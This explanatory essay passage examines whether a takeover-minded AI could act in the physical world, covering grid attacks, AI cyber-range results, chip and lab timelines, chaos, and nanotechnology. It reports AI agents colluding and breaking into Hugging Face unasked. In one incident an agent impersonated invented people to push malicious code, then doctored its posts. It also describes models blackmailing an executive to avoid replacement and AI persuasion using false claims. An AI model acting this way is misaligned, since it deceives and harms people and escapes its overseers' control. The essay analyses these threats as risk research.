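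The attacks on Ukraine's grid reached far more people but did less lasting damage. In the spring of 2015, hackers whom Western governments have linked to Russian military intelligence got into the office networks of three regional electricity companies. They spent at least six months collecting passwords and learning how the companies ran their substations. On 23 December, as some operators watched their cursors move, the hackers opened breakers at about 30 substations and cut power to about 225,000 customers. Crews drove out and closed the breakers by hand, restoring power within six hours. The hackers had also wrecked communications devices, so the companies had to run some equipment manually for months.

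A year later, a second attack cut off about a fifth of Kyiv's electricity for just over an hour. This time software sent the commands to the breakers automatically. Joe Slowik of Dragos, an industrial security company, argued in 2019 that the attackers had intended to do much more harm by also disabling protective equipment, so that engineers hurrying to restore power might damage the grid. Mistakes in their code prevented them from disabling it.

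These cases give critics reasonable grounds to doubt that hackers could easily disable a whole country. Well-funded states spent months or years preparing, and their victims recovered in anywhere from an hour to several months. But the victims recovered because they had spare centrifuges, or because crews could reach every open breaker. Replacing a large transformer can take more than a year, so an attack that destroyed many at once, which nobody has carried out, would cause a much longer outage than one that only switched equipment off. An AI might read the stolen manuals in an afternoon, but it would still need equipment to test its code on.

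### What AI systems did in 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, builds simulated networks and measures how far an AI can get through them. One, "The Last Ones", imitates a corporate network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human professional 20 hours. The other, "Cooling Tower", is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

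In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the corporate range, in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It failed at Cooling Tower, but it got stuck on ordinary office computing there, so the result shows little about its skill with industrial equipment. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that a newer version of the same model finished the corporate range in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten.

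Both ranges are easier to attack than a real plant. AISI gives the model initial access to the network, nobody defends it, and there is no penalty for setting off alarms. A simulation also can't show how quickly a repair crew could drive out and fix the damage. But these scores will soon be out of date. In February AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and the next two models it tested exceeded that trend.

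From December 2025 to February 2026, an unidentified attacker used Claude and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into nine Mexican government bodies. Help Net Security reports that the attacker was looking for data to steal at Monterrey's water utility until Claude identified the gateway to the industrial network and explained why it mattered, supplying knowledge the attacker lacked. When told to attack the gateway, Claude tried to guess passwords, but the utility's passwords were good enough to keep it out. Dragos, which examined the intrusion, found no evidence that the attacker saw anything beyond the gateway.

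In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, without anyone telling them to. Agents are models that carry out long tasks using software tools. OpenAI first said, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, that the agents were trying to get the solutions to a cybersecurity test. In August, the research organisation METR published a *Brief independent investigation* of the attack. It found that about 1,200 agents that should have been working separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had authorised. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to work out how the test was scored.

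None of this involved controlling physical machinery such as valves or breakers. But the Hugging Face case weakens Lee's picture of a rogue AI as a brilliant individual without followers, like Turing or Szilard, because hundreds of agents found one another and worked together on something their owners hadn't asked for.

### People who are paid, persuaded, deceived or threatened

In another incident that month, an agent tried to use a person. AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models, deliberately giving them open internet access and switching off some of the developers' safety filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), an agent went beyond the test and took action against real people or organisations in ten of the runs. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

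In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. Each change to such a project needs approval from a maintainer, a volunteer or employee who looks after it. The agent looked up the project's maintainers and posed as several invented people to press one of them to approve its change. When somebody challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless, but the maintainer refused to approve it.

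AISI found no resulting harm in the real world and warns against reading too much into a few events under unusual conditions. In some runs, a badly worded task led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed without breaking the rules, and AISI can't tell to what extent the agent thought the situation was fictional. But nobody had told it to deceive anyone. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that two testing bodies found such cases in July, and that the models sometimes compromised outside systems.

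People can already get strangers to do physical things from a distance. In March 2024 a group of men burned down part of a London warehouse that held aid for Ukraine. Their organiser, Dylan Earl, had taken instructions over the messaging app Telegram from the Russian mercenary group Wagner, which didn't need to send anyone to London. The police still caught the men, and a judge sentenced Earl to 17 years in prison.

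Helpers don't have to know what they are helping with. In 2017 two women at Kuala Lumpur airport killed Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, by rubbing a nerve agent on his face. Both said they thought they were filming a prank for television. However, the men who recruited them had met them in person, rehearsed with them and brought the poison, which somebody had to make.

AI systems have begun to hire people on a very small scale. In Project Vend, an experiment that Anthropic described in 2025, Claude ran a shop in the company's office for about a month and lost money. It could ask staff at Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner, to restock the shelves for an hourly fee. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents book people for errands. Reece Rogers, reporting for *Wired*, offered his services there and found very little work, most of it publicity for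 AI companies. An AI could probably arrange for someone to collect a parcel today, but nobody has shown one managing a building site.

The evidence on threats is weaker. In 2025 Anthropic put 16 models from several companies in charge of email at an invented firm. The models learned that an executive was having an affair and was about to replace them. Many tried blackmail, and Claude Opus 4 did so in 96% of its runs. Anthropic had set up the story to leave the models few other options. Since the executive didn't exist, the experiment also couldn't show whether a real one would have given in.

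Persuasion is the method with the best data. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it in writing with a persuader, typically for 14 minutes. The researchers didn't tell them whether the persuader was human. A control group chatted with an AI about a nonpolitical topic.

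| Persuader | Shift in opinion compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen laypeople | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, had three weeks' notice and could win £1,000. No person in the first two experiments outperformed the average AI by a statistically significant margin. But when the researchers limited an AI to a debater's message length and writing speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. An unrestricted AI replied with 294 words in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. It won by making more claims, around 37 per conversation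 compared with 12 for the restricted version, and false claims worked about as well as true ones.

The fourth experiment measured how much of a £1 bonus participants gave to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. Compared with the control group, canvassers increased the average gift by about 7p and the AI by about 21p.

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026. Five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was too small to detect. The researchers also offered a new £1 bonus to people from the donation experiment and found no effect from either the AI or the humans.

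An AI that needs somebody to sign for a delivery only has to persuade that person briefly. If it needs loyal followers for years, it will have to keep talking to them, and Hackenburg and colleagues say that nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate. The larger gap is between what the participants were asked to do and what an AI might need people to do. Giving a few pence to a well-known charity costs almost nothing, and nobody asked the participants to break the law, risk their jobs or do heavy physical work.

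The study measures the average person, but an AI may need only one gullible accomplice out of everyone with an internet connection, as in Yudkowsky's story about the beaker. The agent in the AISI test had a harder job because it needed approval from a maintainer of that particular project, who had the skill to see what was wrong with the code. An AI has a good chance when any of a million people will do, but a much worse one when it has to persuade a particular engineer who holds the key to a control room.

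### What borrowed hands can and can't do

Defenders of the scenarios think these channels are enough. Karnofsky's AIs and Sable, the AI in Yudkowsky and Soares's scenario, both work through people they have hired or deceived. Defenders argue that a superintelligence could earn or steal the money for this within days or weeks, and that it could act without new technology by doing more of what criminals and spies do now.

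They also describe a slower version that relies less on crime. An AI gives its company such good advice that managers stop checking it. Competitors have to trust their own AIs as much or lose business, and the first AI gains influence over those systems too. Companies and armies buy the robots it designs because the robots are good. By the time anyone wonders who is in charge, the AI controls the readings they would use to find out, much as malware controlled the screens at Natanz. People would take almost every step in this story willingly, and the premise that an AI has few actuators doesn't rule it out. Sienicki and Sienicki make the related point that a system doesn't have to escape containment if its operators keep giving it more access to make it more useful.

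Those who think an AI could take over by acting through people often cite Stalin. He took over the Soviet Union through appointments, alliances and patience, without building an army or a factory, and other people did the physical work. But he already held a senior post in a government that controlled the country. He also needed most of the 1920s to defeat his rivals, so his rise is better evidence that a takeover can work through people than that it can happen fast.

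The incidents of 2026 affected only digital systems, as critics can point out. The Monterrey attack stopped at the gateway, and the agents at Hugging Face were looking for information. But the agents in the July incidents were trying to pass computing tests. They had no reason to tamper with physical equipment such as pumps, so we can't conclude much from the fact that they didn't.

Machinery does only what somebody built it to do. Hacked breakers can black out a city, but they can't make more breakers. An AI that hacks a refrigeration plant can only keep food cold or ruin the compressors. Car factories are more flexible, since new instructions can make a robot arm weld a different shape, but somebody still has to bring it different parts. Network access therefore gives an AI far more power to break things than to make them. This limit matters a great deal if the AI has to build something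 that doesn't exist yet, but little if its aim is blackmail or chaos.

An AI can get new things built by working through people, but this attracts attention. The agent that pestered the maintainer left a public trail, and a member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it in a secure environment. AISI's security team noticed odd network traffic and shut everything down within an hour. An AI that can try a thousand times without consequences will eventually succeed, but one that loses its servers after the first failure has to be much more careful. These detections offer critics of the catastrophe scenarios only limited reassurance, because the agents had been misbehaving for three days before the alarm went off, and AISI says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

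Secrecy is also easier when each helper knows only a small part. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people, most of whom didn't know they were working on an atomic bomb. But it had the American government's land, money, guards and power to censor the press. A rogue AI posing as a series of small companies would have to hire, pay and supply its workers without that support, while answering routine questions from banks, tax offices and neighbours. Its workers would also pour concrete no faster than anyone else, however clever their instructions were.

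## How far faster thinking speeds up physical work

Critics who say that faster thinking does little to speed up physical work have in mind cases like concrete on a building site, which takes about 28 days to reach the strength that engineers usually design for. Their opponents expect a superintelligence to find faster methods. For example, a factory that casts concrete parts indoors can warm them with steam and lift them out of their moulds the next day.

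Physical projects are slow for at least four reasons. Some processes take a fixed time. Theory often can't show how a design will behave, so someone has to build and test it. Some skills come only with practice. Some systems are too chaotic to predict.

### Amdahl's law

A formula from computing shows how much a project gains when only part of it speeds up. In 1967 Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, pointed out that extra processors speed up only the parts of a program that they can share, so the remaining parts set a limit. In a physical project, let p be the share of the time that people spend thinking, and s the factor by which AI accelerates the thinking. If everything else takes as long as before, then

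speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a project takes ten months, six of them spent thinking and four waiting for parts, tests and deliveries, so that p, the share of time spent thinking, is 60%. If thinking becomes ten times faster, the project takes 4.6 months. Even if thinking took no time at all, the four months of waiting would remain, so the project could become at most 2.5 times as fast.

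But a cleverer AI might also produce a better design that needs fewer tests. If that halves the waiting, the project takes two months and is five times as fast. The table gives the speed-up for other cases.

| Share of time spent thinking | Infinitely fast thinking | The same, with half the waiting | The same, with a tenth of the waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 2.5 times | 12.5 times |
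| 60% | 2.5 times | 5 times | 25 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 20 times | 100 times |

Both sides can accept this arithmetic and still disagree about whether intelligence reduces the number of trials. They will expect a result near the left of the table if they believe an AI would need as many prototypes as people do, and near the right if they believe it would get most things right the first time.

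The formula assumes that thinking and waiting happen at different times. If engineers already think while they wait for parts, faster thinking saves them less time. A company with a million AIs could also run hundreds of projects at once, which would let it finish more projects each year but wouldn't make any single project finish sooner.

### Chips and ships

Hotz, who blogs as geohot, gives two examples of delays that he thinks no AI could shorten. Goods from China take three weeks by boat, and a chip takes three months to make with "humans barely in the loop". He adds that parts arrive out of specification or fail at random after 20 minutes.

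Hotz himself says that shipping by boat is the cheap option. A company in a hurry can pay for air freight, and an AI with money could do the same for anything small enough to fly. Faulty parts cause a different kind of delay, because each one requires another delivery. An AI could order from three suppliers at once, or design a product that works even with poorly made parts. It would then wait for fewer deliveries, though each would take as long as before.

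Hotz's figure of three months for making chips is about right on average, but it is too short for the advanced chips that AI runs on. The Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade body, says it takes about 12 weeks on average to finish a wafer, the disc of silicon on which a factory makes many chips together. Its article, republished by EMSNow, gives 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes and up to 26 weeks in total, including assembly and testing. ECIA, a trade association for electronic components, gives a similar range, from 12 weeks to more than six months.

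However, he is wrong that "it just takes 3 months", because wafers spend most of their time in the factory waiting for machines, as an engineer at the chipmaker Microchip explains in an article for EmbeddedRelated. An advanced chip can need 80 or more layers, each of which goes through many of the same machines and typically takes a day or two. A single machine can cost millions of dollars, so owners keep them all busy, and queues lengthen steeply as a factory approaches full capacity. SIA's *Increasing Chip Production* (2022) shows that factories ran at over 95% of capacity during the chip shortage, although the industry counts anything above 80% as full.

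A factory could shorten the queue by starting fewer wafers, but would then make fewer chips. An AI could pay to move one batch to the front, but if it wanted as many chips as possible, it would have to accept the queue or build more factories, which take 18 to 24 months each on average, according to SIA.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, estimate that a new chip factory would take three to five years. Sanders had advised chip companies and was working at OpenAI when they wrote the paper. In their account, the wait for chips grows with the size of the order. Anyone can rent ten AI chips from a cloud company within seconds, but 1,000 new ones take weeks or months to arrive, and ten million would require new factories. People can do much of the building in parallel, but they have to make some tools before they can use them to make others, and Allyn-Feuer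 and Sanders think this sequence sets a minimum time. They call their figures illustrative and base them on how fast people have built such things so far.

### Experiments that thinking might replace

Yudkowsky took an extreme position in 2008 when he suggested that a superintelligence watching a falling apple on a webcam would be considering general relativity as a possible explanation by the third frame. He may be right, but Newton's and Einstein's predictions for the fall differ by far less than a webcam can measure, so the AI would need other observations to choose between the two theories. It could think of any number of hypotheses, but it would still need data to rule most of them out.

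Sometimes people already have that data, and calculation can replace many trials. By Boeing's account, its engineers tested about 77 wing designs in wind tunnels for the 767, which first flew in 1981, but only around ten for the 787, because computer simulations had eliminated the others. The theory of airflow was good enough for the simulations to do this. Although Boeing had cut trials in the part of the project it understood best, airlines still got the 787 more than three years late, partly because fasteners were in short supply and suppliers delivered unfinished sections.

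In other cases, nobody can calculate the answer. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine in about two days in January 2020, and American regulators authorised it in December. Much of the time between went on manufacturing and on trials, the largest of which had 30,000 volunteers and couldn't finish until enough of them had caught the disease. Infinitely fast thinking would have saved two days, but saving months would have required a way to know the vaccine was safe and effective without giving it to anyone. A hostile AI would ignore safety and regulators, but it would still have reason to check that its plan worked.

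OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a company that builds automated laboratories, had the AI model GPT-5 run experiments to find a cheaper way to make proteins without living cells. The model proposed mixtures of ingredients, robots in Boston prepared and measured them, and the model used the results to plan the next round. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, reports that the robots tested 29,527 mixtures on 480 plates in six rounds over six months. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) gives higher totals, more than 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates. The cheapest mixture made a test protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the previous record of $698.

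GPT-5 needed about an hour per round to analyse the results and plan the next experiments, according to Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*. Its analysis and planning took six of the project's roughly 4,400 hours. By Amdahl's law, an infinitely fast model would have finished the project about 0.1% sooner.

The chemistry doesn't explain the six months either. Each mixture had to sit for about 20 hours, so if all the plates in a round had run side by side, the waiting would have totaled five days. People still had to prepare the ingredients, load and unload the machines, and adjust solutions that the robots couldn't dispense accurately. They also bought ingredients that the model proposed, except for most of the enzymes, which nobody sold. When the model was given a longer list of ingredients, its recipes included so many that they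 called for a negative amount of water, so technicians ran them at a slightly larger volume. Better automation could remove much of this work, so the project is little evidence that six months is near a physical minimum.

It is harder to tell whether the model reduced the number of trials. Nearly 30,000 mixtures is a lot, and the robots' main advantage was that they could test hundreds at once. But Smith and colleagues report one sign that reasoning replaced some experiments. Before they showed GPT-5 the paper reporting the previous record, it had suggested several ingredients that turned out to be important in that paper.

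After the team gave the model that paper, internet access and data analysis tools, it beat the record in three rounds lasting two months. But at about the time it provided these, the team also improved two of the main ingredients itself, so nobody can say how much of the gain came from the model. Finding out would require giving human chemists the same robots and comparing the results. The project also covered just one protein, and the researchers work for the companies that sell the model and the laboratory. Michael Jewett of Stanford, whose group held the previous record, had no such stake and told Scientific American that the result was "a pretty big deal".

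Sabine Hossenfelder, the physicist who wrote the Nautilus reply to Aschenbrenner, thinks AI will run short of data about the physical world. She argues that companies have already trained their models on much of what is online, but the models still lack knowledge that exists only in people's heads and information about properties of objects that nobody can work out from a video. Aschenbrenner answers that robots will collect the data. Hossenfelder asks who will build those robots, since the factories would need materials and the mines supplying them would need more robots. She expects a robot revolution to take decades at best.

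Existing mines and factories would start her circle by building the first robots, but how quickly the rest could follow depends on the growth of industry as a whole. An AI can also collect some physical data without owning a robot. In March 2026 Ginkgo began selling experiments in its automated laboratory to outside researchers, from $39 a run. But a laboratory that mixes and measures liquids can't be used to test how a bearing wears or how a tyre grips a wet road. New laboratories are also slow to build. The American energy department is paying Ginkgo to build one with 97 robots, which is due to open by 2030.

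Hossenfelder thinks that AI could make many discoveries from published papers alone, since no human can read them all. For instance, it might find that a drug which failed against one illness could treat another. That would replace years of searching, but doctors would still have to try the drug on patients.

### Tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of laser. He found that no laboratory had succeeded using written sources alone, and that every successful team had been in contact with people who had already built one.

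If text can't convey such skills, an AI that has read everything may still be unable to teach a beginner laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that together imitate the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without language models. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with some of the usual safety filters switched off.

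Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit, which makes it weaker support for the critics than it first appears. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

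After seeing the results, the researchers pooled all five tasks to get a more sensitive estimate. It suggests that models make a beginner about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a modest handicap and a large advantage. People with models also tended to get further through each task, even when they didn't finish it.

Results are mixed on whether AI models reduce the number of trials people need. When growing cells, people with models succeeded about six days sooner and in fewer attempts than people without them. When assembling DNA, they asked for materials sooner but were no more likely to ask for the right ones, because the models often made mistakes.

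Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, which suggests that people learn some of these skills better by watching than by reading. But tacit knowledge was less of an obstacle than the researchers expected. They thought growing cells would be hard without a mentor, but 55% of the people without models managed it.

The trial measured how much models from mid-2025 could help beginners who already had an equipped laboratory. An AI that hired experienced technicians would get their tacit knowledge along with their labour. Once one robot has learned a skill, its owner can copy the software to every other robot of the same type, whereas each human apprentice has to learn the skill from scratch.

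### What nobody can predict

Even an AI with perfect skill and unlimited time to think could not predict some things. Heninger (2023) works through a simplified example in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts. Three round bumpers stand in a triangle, and the player tries to keep the ball bouncing between them for as long as possible. Each bumper has a radius R of 2 cm, and the gap L between any two is at least 5 cm.

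If the ball is off course by a small distance e, the angle at which it hits the curved surface changes by at least e/R, and its direction after the bounce changes by twice as much. By the time the ball has crossed the gap, the error has grown to at least 2L/R times its original size. With these measurements, every bounce multiplies the error by at least five.

After 12 bounces, an initial error the width of an atom has grown by a factor of about 244 million, to 2.4 cm, which is enough to make the ball miss a bumper. Quantum mechanics prevents anyone from placing the ball much more precisely than to within an atom's width, so no intelligence could predict the game further ahead. A player who launched the ball a thousand times more accurately could predict only about four more bounces.

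The usual reply is that an AI only has to outperform people, not overcome the limits of physics. A pinball player who never got tired or distracted would win almost every tournament, even though the 12-bounce limit applied to everyone. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* adds that if unpredictability stopped an AI from carrying out ambitious plans, it would also stop people, who carry them out all the time.

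AI Impacts makes a more limited claim on its wiki, that chaos severely limits some predictions but often leaves others possible, such as statistical ones. For example, nobody can say whether it will rain on a particular afternoon next year, but farmers know which months are wet. Heninger also points out that good pinball players avoid the bumpers. They catch the ball on a flipper and aim for ramps, where they can predict what it will do. A reader commenting on a companion post, *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, generalised from this, arguing that intelligence means steering events towards a result, which doesn't require predicting everything along the way. A thermostat, for example, keeps a room at 20 degrees without forecasting the weather.

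Chaos would still hinder an AI, because steering depends on feedback. A thermostat can't respond until the room cools, and an AI guiding a war or a building project has to wait for news of how the last step went. Faster thinking lets it respond sooner once the news arrives, but doesn't shorten the wait. An AI that tried to win with a single secret strike would have no chance to correct its mistakes, so unpredictability is a much bigger problem for that plan than for a slow takeover in which it could adjust as it went.

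## Molecular machines as a substitute for factories

An AI with molecular nanotechnology wouldn't have to wait for cargo ships or new chip factories. If one tiny machine could copy itself from common materials, 40 doublings would produce about a trillion machines, which could then build whatever the AI wanted. The AI would still need a laboratory to make the first one, but it wouldn't need mines, steelworks or car plants.

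People who argue that molecular machines could replace factories often merge three claims. The first, which nobody disputes, is that living cells already copy themselves. The second is that people can design proteins, the molecules that carry out most of a cell's functions, to order. The third and boldest is that non-living machines could place atoms freely and outperform life. An AI could replace factories this way only if the third claim is true, because biology can't make steel or a crystal of silicon. Even an AI that could grow any organism couldn't grow one of today's computer chips, and if it grew animal-like workers to make chips, they would still need a chip factory.

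### Drexler and Smalley

The engineer Eric Drexler popularised the idea in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. He proposed "molecular assemblers", devices that would guide chemical reactions by holding reactive molecules in precise positions. Richard Smalley, who had won a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, thought such devices were physically impossible. *Chemical & Engineering News* printed four letters between them as *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003).

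In ordinary chemistry, molecules drift in a liquid or gas until they collide, and the chemist picks conditions in which most collisions give the right product. Drexler's machines would bring the molecules together mechanically and keep others out of reach, which would prevent most unwanted reactions. He calculated that with well-chosen molecules, a device could carry out about a million steps a second, as reliably as a computer switches bits. Conveyors would carry the products to larger devices, which would join them into larger parts. The whole factory would fit on a desk and could build another. A moving part a million times smaller can move a million times as often, so each gram of machinery would make a million times as much.

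Smalley had two objections, which *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* calls "sticky fingers" and "fat fingers". Atoms would stick to whatever held them, and there wouldn't be room for all the fingers needed to control a reaction. Drexler replied that he had never proposed fingers. The atoms in a molecule are already bonded to one another, and enzymes, the proteins that speed up reactions in cells, work without fingers.

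Smalley then asked what Drexler would use instead. Known enzymes work in water, he wrote, so a machine that relied on them could make little beyond the materials of living things. Without water, Drexler would need chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries". Drexler replied that his factories would contain no enzymes, and that a designer who got the wrong product could change the positions, the molecules or the target. In the last of the four letters, Smalley wrote that pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but usually the wrong one. He expected the list of reactions that worked reliably to be very short.

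The argument about fingers fails because it applies to a machine that Drexler hadn't proposed. The argument about the short list is much better, and only experiments could settle it.

Drexler's claims were also more modest than their reputation suggests. He told Open Philanthropy that his proposal didn't include a universal assembler that could make any object. In his letters to Smalley, he wrote that his factories would contain no roaming swarms of self-copying robots. The Nanofactory Collaboration, a group that tried to develop such a factory, describes a machine that takes in simple fuels such as natural gas or propane and needs electricity and cooling. An AI that owned one could do without a steelworks but would still need a gas supply and a power station.

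Yudkowsky's story therefore needs more than Drexler defended. A reader of titotal's LessWrong critique of the idea quotes an older version of the story, which has more stages than the beaker version. The AI orders proteins and mixes them to make a sound-controlled device similar to a ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins. This device builds a better machine, which builds a better one again, until the AI has machines made of diamond-like material. In the 2022 version, these machines use sunlight and air, so they don't need piped gas. Yudkowsky expects them to outperform cells because fairly weak forces hold a protein in shape, while strong bonds run throughout diamond.

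### What researchers had built by 2023

In *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023), titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that name, looked into how far anyone had got. Yudkowsky seems to have invented the phrase "diamondoid bacteria" himself, but real scientists had worked on diamond-like machinery. Two theorists, Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, started the Nanofactory Collaboration in the early 2000s with a plan in four steps:

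1. Make single reactions work on diamond by mechanical positioning, which they called mechanosynthesis.
2. Use such reactions to assemble complex structures.
3. Run huge numbers of them in parallel.
4. Build a nanofactory that can make many things, including another nanofactory.

They hoped to finish the first three steps by 2023 and to have nanofactories on the market by 2030.

As far as titotal could tell, all of the project's listed publications were theoretical. One paper simulated a tool that places a pair of carbon atoms on diamond. A tool that small can't grip anything, so it has to bond to its cargo and then break the bond at the right moment. titotal compares this to laying bricks by gluing your hand to each one and then ripping your hand away. In the simulation, the better of two versions failed to deposit the carbon four times out of five. Two tools that met could also fuse, and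 a tool that brushed against another could pull off hydrogen atoms and stop working. A later paper reported that the tool succeeded every time in a more advanced simulation, which titotal finds hard to believe.

Only one experimental team joined the project, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham. It spent ten months on diamond and got a few images of the surface, which were too blurred to show whether a pair of carbon atoms had landed there. The team then moved to silicon, where it flipped a tiny mechanical switch with the tip of a microscope. titotal found barely any mention of the diamond research after 2013.

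The collaboration had therefore not completed its first step. Even after that, a free-living machine would have to place atom after atom without jamming, gather its own carbon, power itself and move around. titotal guessed that building one would take at least 60 years at the current rate of research, if it ever happened. Moriarty said nobody had yet assembled even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure with this kind of microscope.

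A machine operating outdoors would also compete with organisms for materials. *grey goo is unlikely* points out that a shortage of iron often limits the growth of algae and bacteria, so a machine that needed a lot of anything rare would face the same problem. According to *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*, Freitas thought runaway self-copying machines were possible but would give off enough heat for people to detect and stop them.

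### How defenders replied

Kokotajlo, who later led *AI 2027*, replied that titotal had measured the progress of ordinary human science. He wanted to know whether a million superintelligences could build a nanofactory within a few years. He thought there was about an 80% chance that a self-copying nanofactory made of diamond-like material is possible at all, while titotal put the chance at 10% or less. But both were about 95% confident that some self-copying machine more impressive than a bacterium could exist if designers could use any material. They disagreed mainly about how long it would take to find one.

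Kokotajlo guessed that the superintelligences had about a 50% chance of building molecular machines in a few years. titotal expected them to fail because the need for experiments would limit their speed. Laboratory staff work at human speed, and building an automated laboratory would probably take more than a few years. Kokotajlo thought a specialised laboratory might take a year or two if the AIs had "an obedient human nation of servants". He admitted that he had made up his 50%, and said that titotal's numbers seemed no better founded.

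This reply gives nanotechnology a different purpose. In the beaker story, it gives physical power to an AI that has almost none. Kokotajlo's AIs already control a country, so titotal asked why they would need nanotechnology at all. They might want it so they can stop depending on the people who run their power stations, but they would no longer be using it to take over.

Yudkowsky replied that he had mostly switched to talking about "covalently bonded" bacteria, because the word "diamondoid" made people panic that there was no known way to build diamond atom by atom. Allowing other strong materials avoids the problems with diamond. But another reader, Muireall, pointed out that designers chose diamond-like parts for their stiffness, which is meant to make each step go exactly as planned. Softer machines would work more like cells, with steps that sometimes fail and a set of other machines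 to repair the damage. They might be easier to build, but there would be less reason to expect them to outperform life.

### Results up to 2026

Protein design has advanced the most. In Yudkowsky's 2008 story, the AI begins by working out how proteins fold. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved one version of that problem, predicting a protein's shape from its sequence. By 2003 David Baker's group at the University of Washington had designed a protein with a shape unknown in nature, and he shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with two of AlphaFold's developers. In 2023 his group reported tests of proteins it had designed with a new AI tool. About a fifth of them stuck to their intended targets, a far higher rate than with older methods. Better design had greatly reduced the number of trials needed, as defenders of the scenarios would expect.

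These results strongly support the claim that people can design proteins to order, but they support the claim about non-living machines much less, because the new molecules are still proteins, which mostly work in water. Yudkowsky was right that an AI would solve protein folding, but nobody has taken the next step in his scenario and turned a batch of proteins into a general-purpose builder.

DNA can also be a building material. Dam (2026), in *DNA Origami Pushes Nanotechnology Toward Smarter Medicine and Electronics*, describes a review of work on folding DNA into chosen shapes, some of which can move. According to the review, problems with stability, scale and manufacturing still limit the technique's use. This too is evidence about designing biological molecules to order.

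The best new evidence on non-living machines comes from CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company whose researchers include Freitas and Merkle. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) describes placing pairs of carbon atoms on silicon in an ultra-high vacuum at 4 degrees above absolute zero.

Their method inverts the usual microscope setup, in which one sharp tip moves over a flat surface. The researchers stand molecules upright on a silicon wafer and hold a tiny flat-topped chip above them. Each molecule carries a pair of carbon atoms under a protective iodine atom. The researchers use voltage to strip two hydrogen atoms from the chip where they want the carbon to go, then remove the iodine. They push the chip and the molecule together in steps of 50 trillionths of a metre until the carbon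 bonds to the chip. When they pull back, the carbon pair breaks off the molecule and stays on the chip. They then move to a fresh molecule for the next pair.

In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) tried the same molecule on silicon without the hydrogen coating. They also redesigned the molecule to remove silicon atoms instead of adding carbon.

| Operation | Successes | Success rate | Source |
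|---|---|---|---|
| Place a carbon pair on prepared silicon | 184 of 197 | 93% | Cowie and colleagues |
| Place a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% | Cowie and colleagues |
| Extend one pair into a chain of four atoms | 45 of 49 | 92% | Cowie and colleagues |
| Extend the other pair in the same way | 27 of 32 | 84% | Cowie and colleagues |
| Place a carbon pair on bare silicon | 107 of 197 | 54% | Blue and colleagues |
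| Remove a silicon atom with the redesigned tool | 163 of 163 | 100% | Blue and colleagues |

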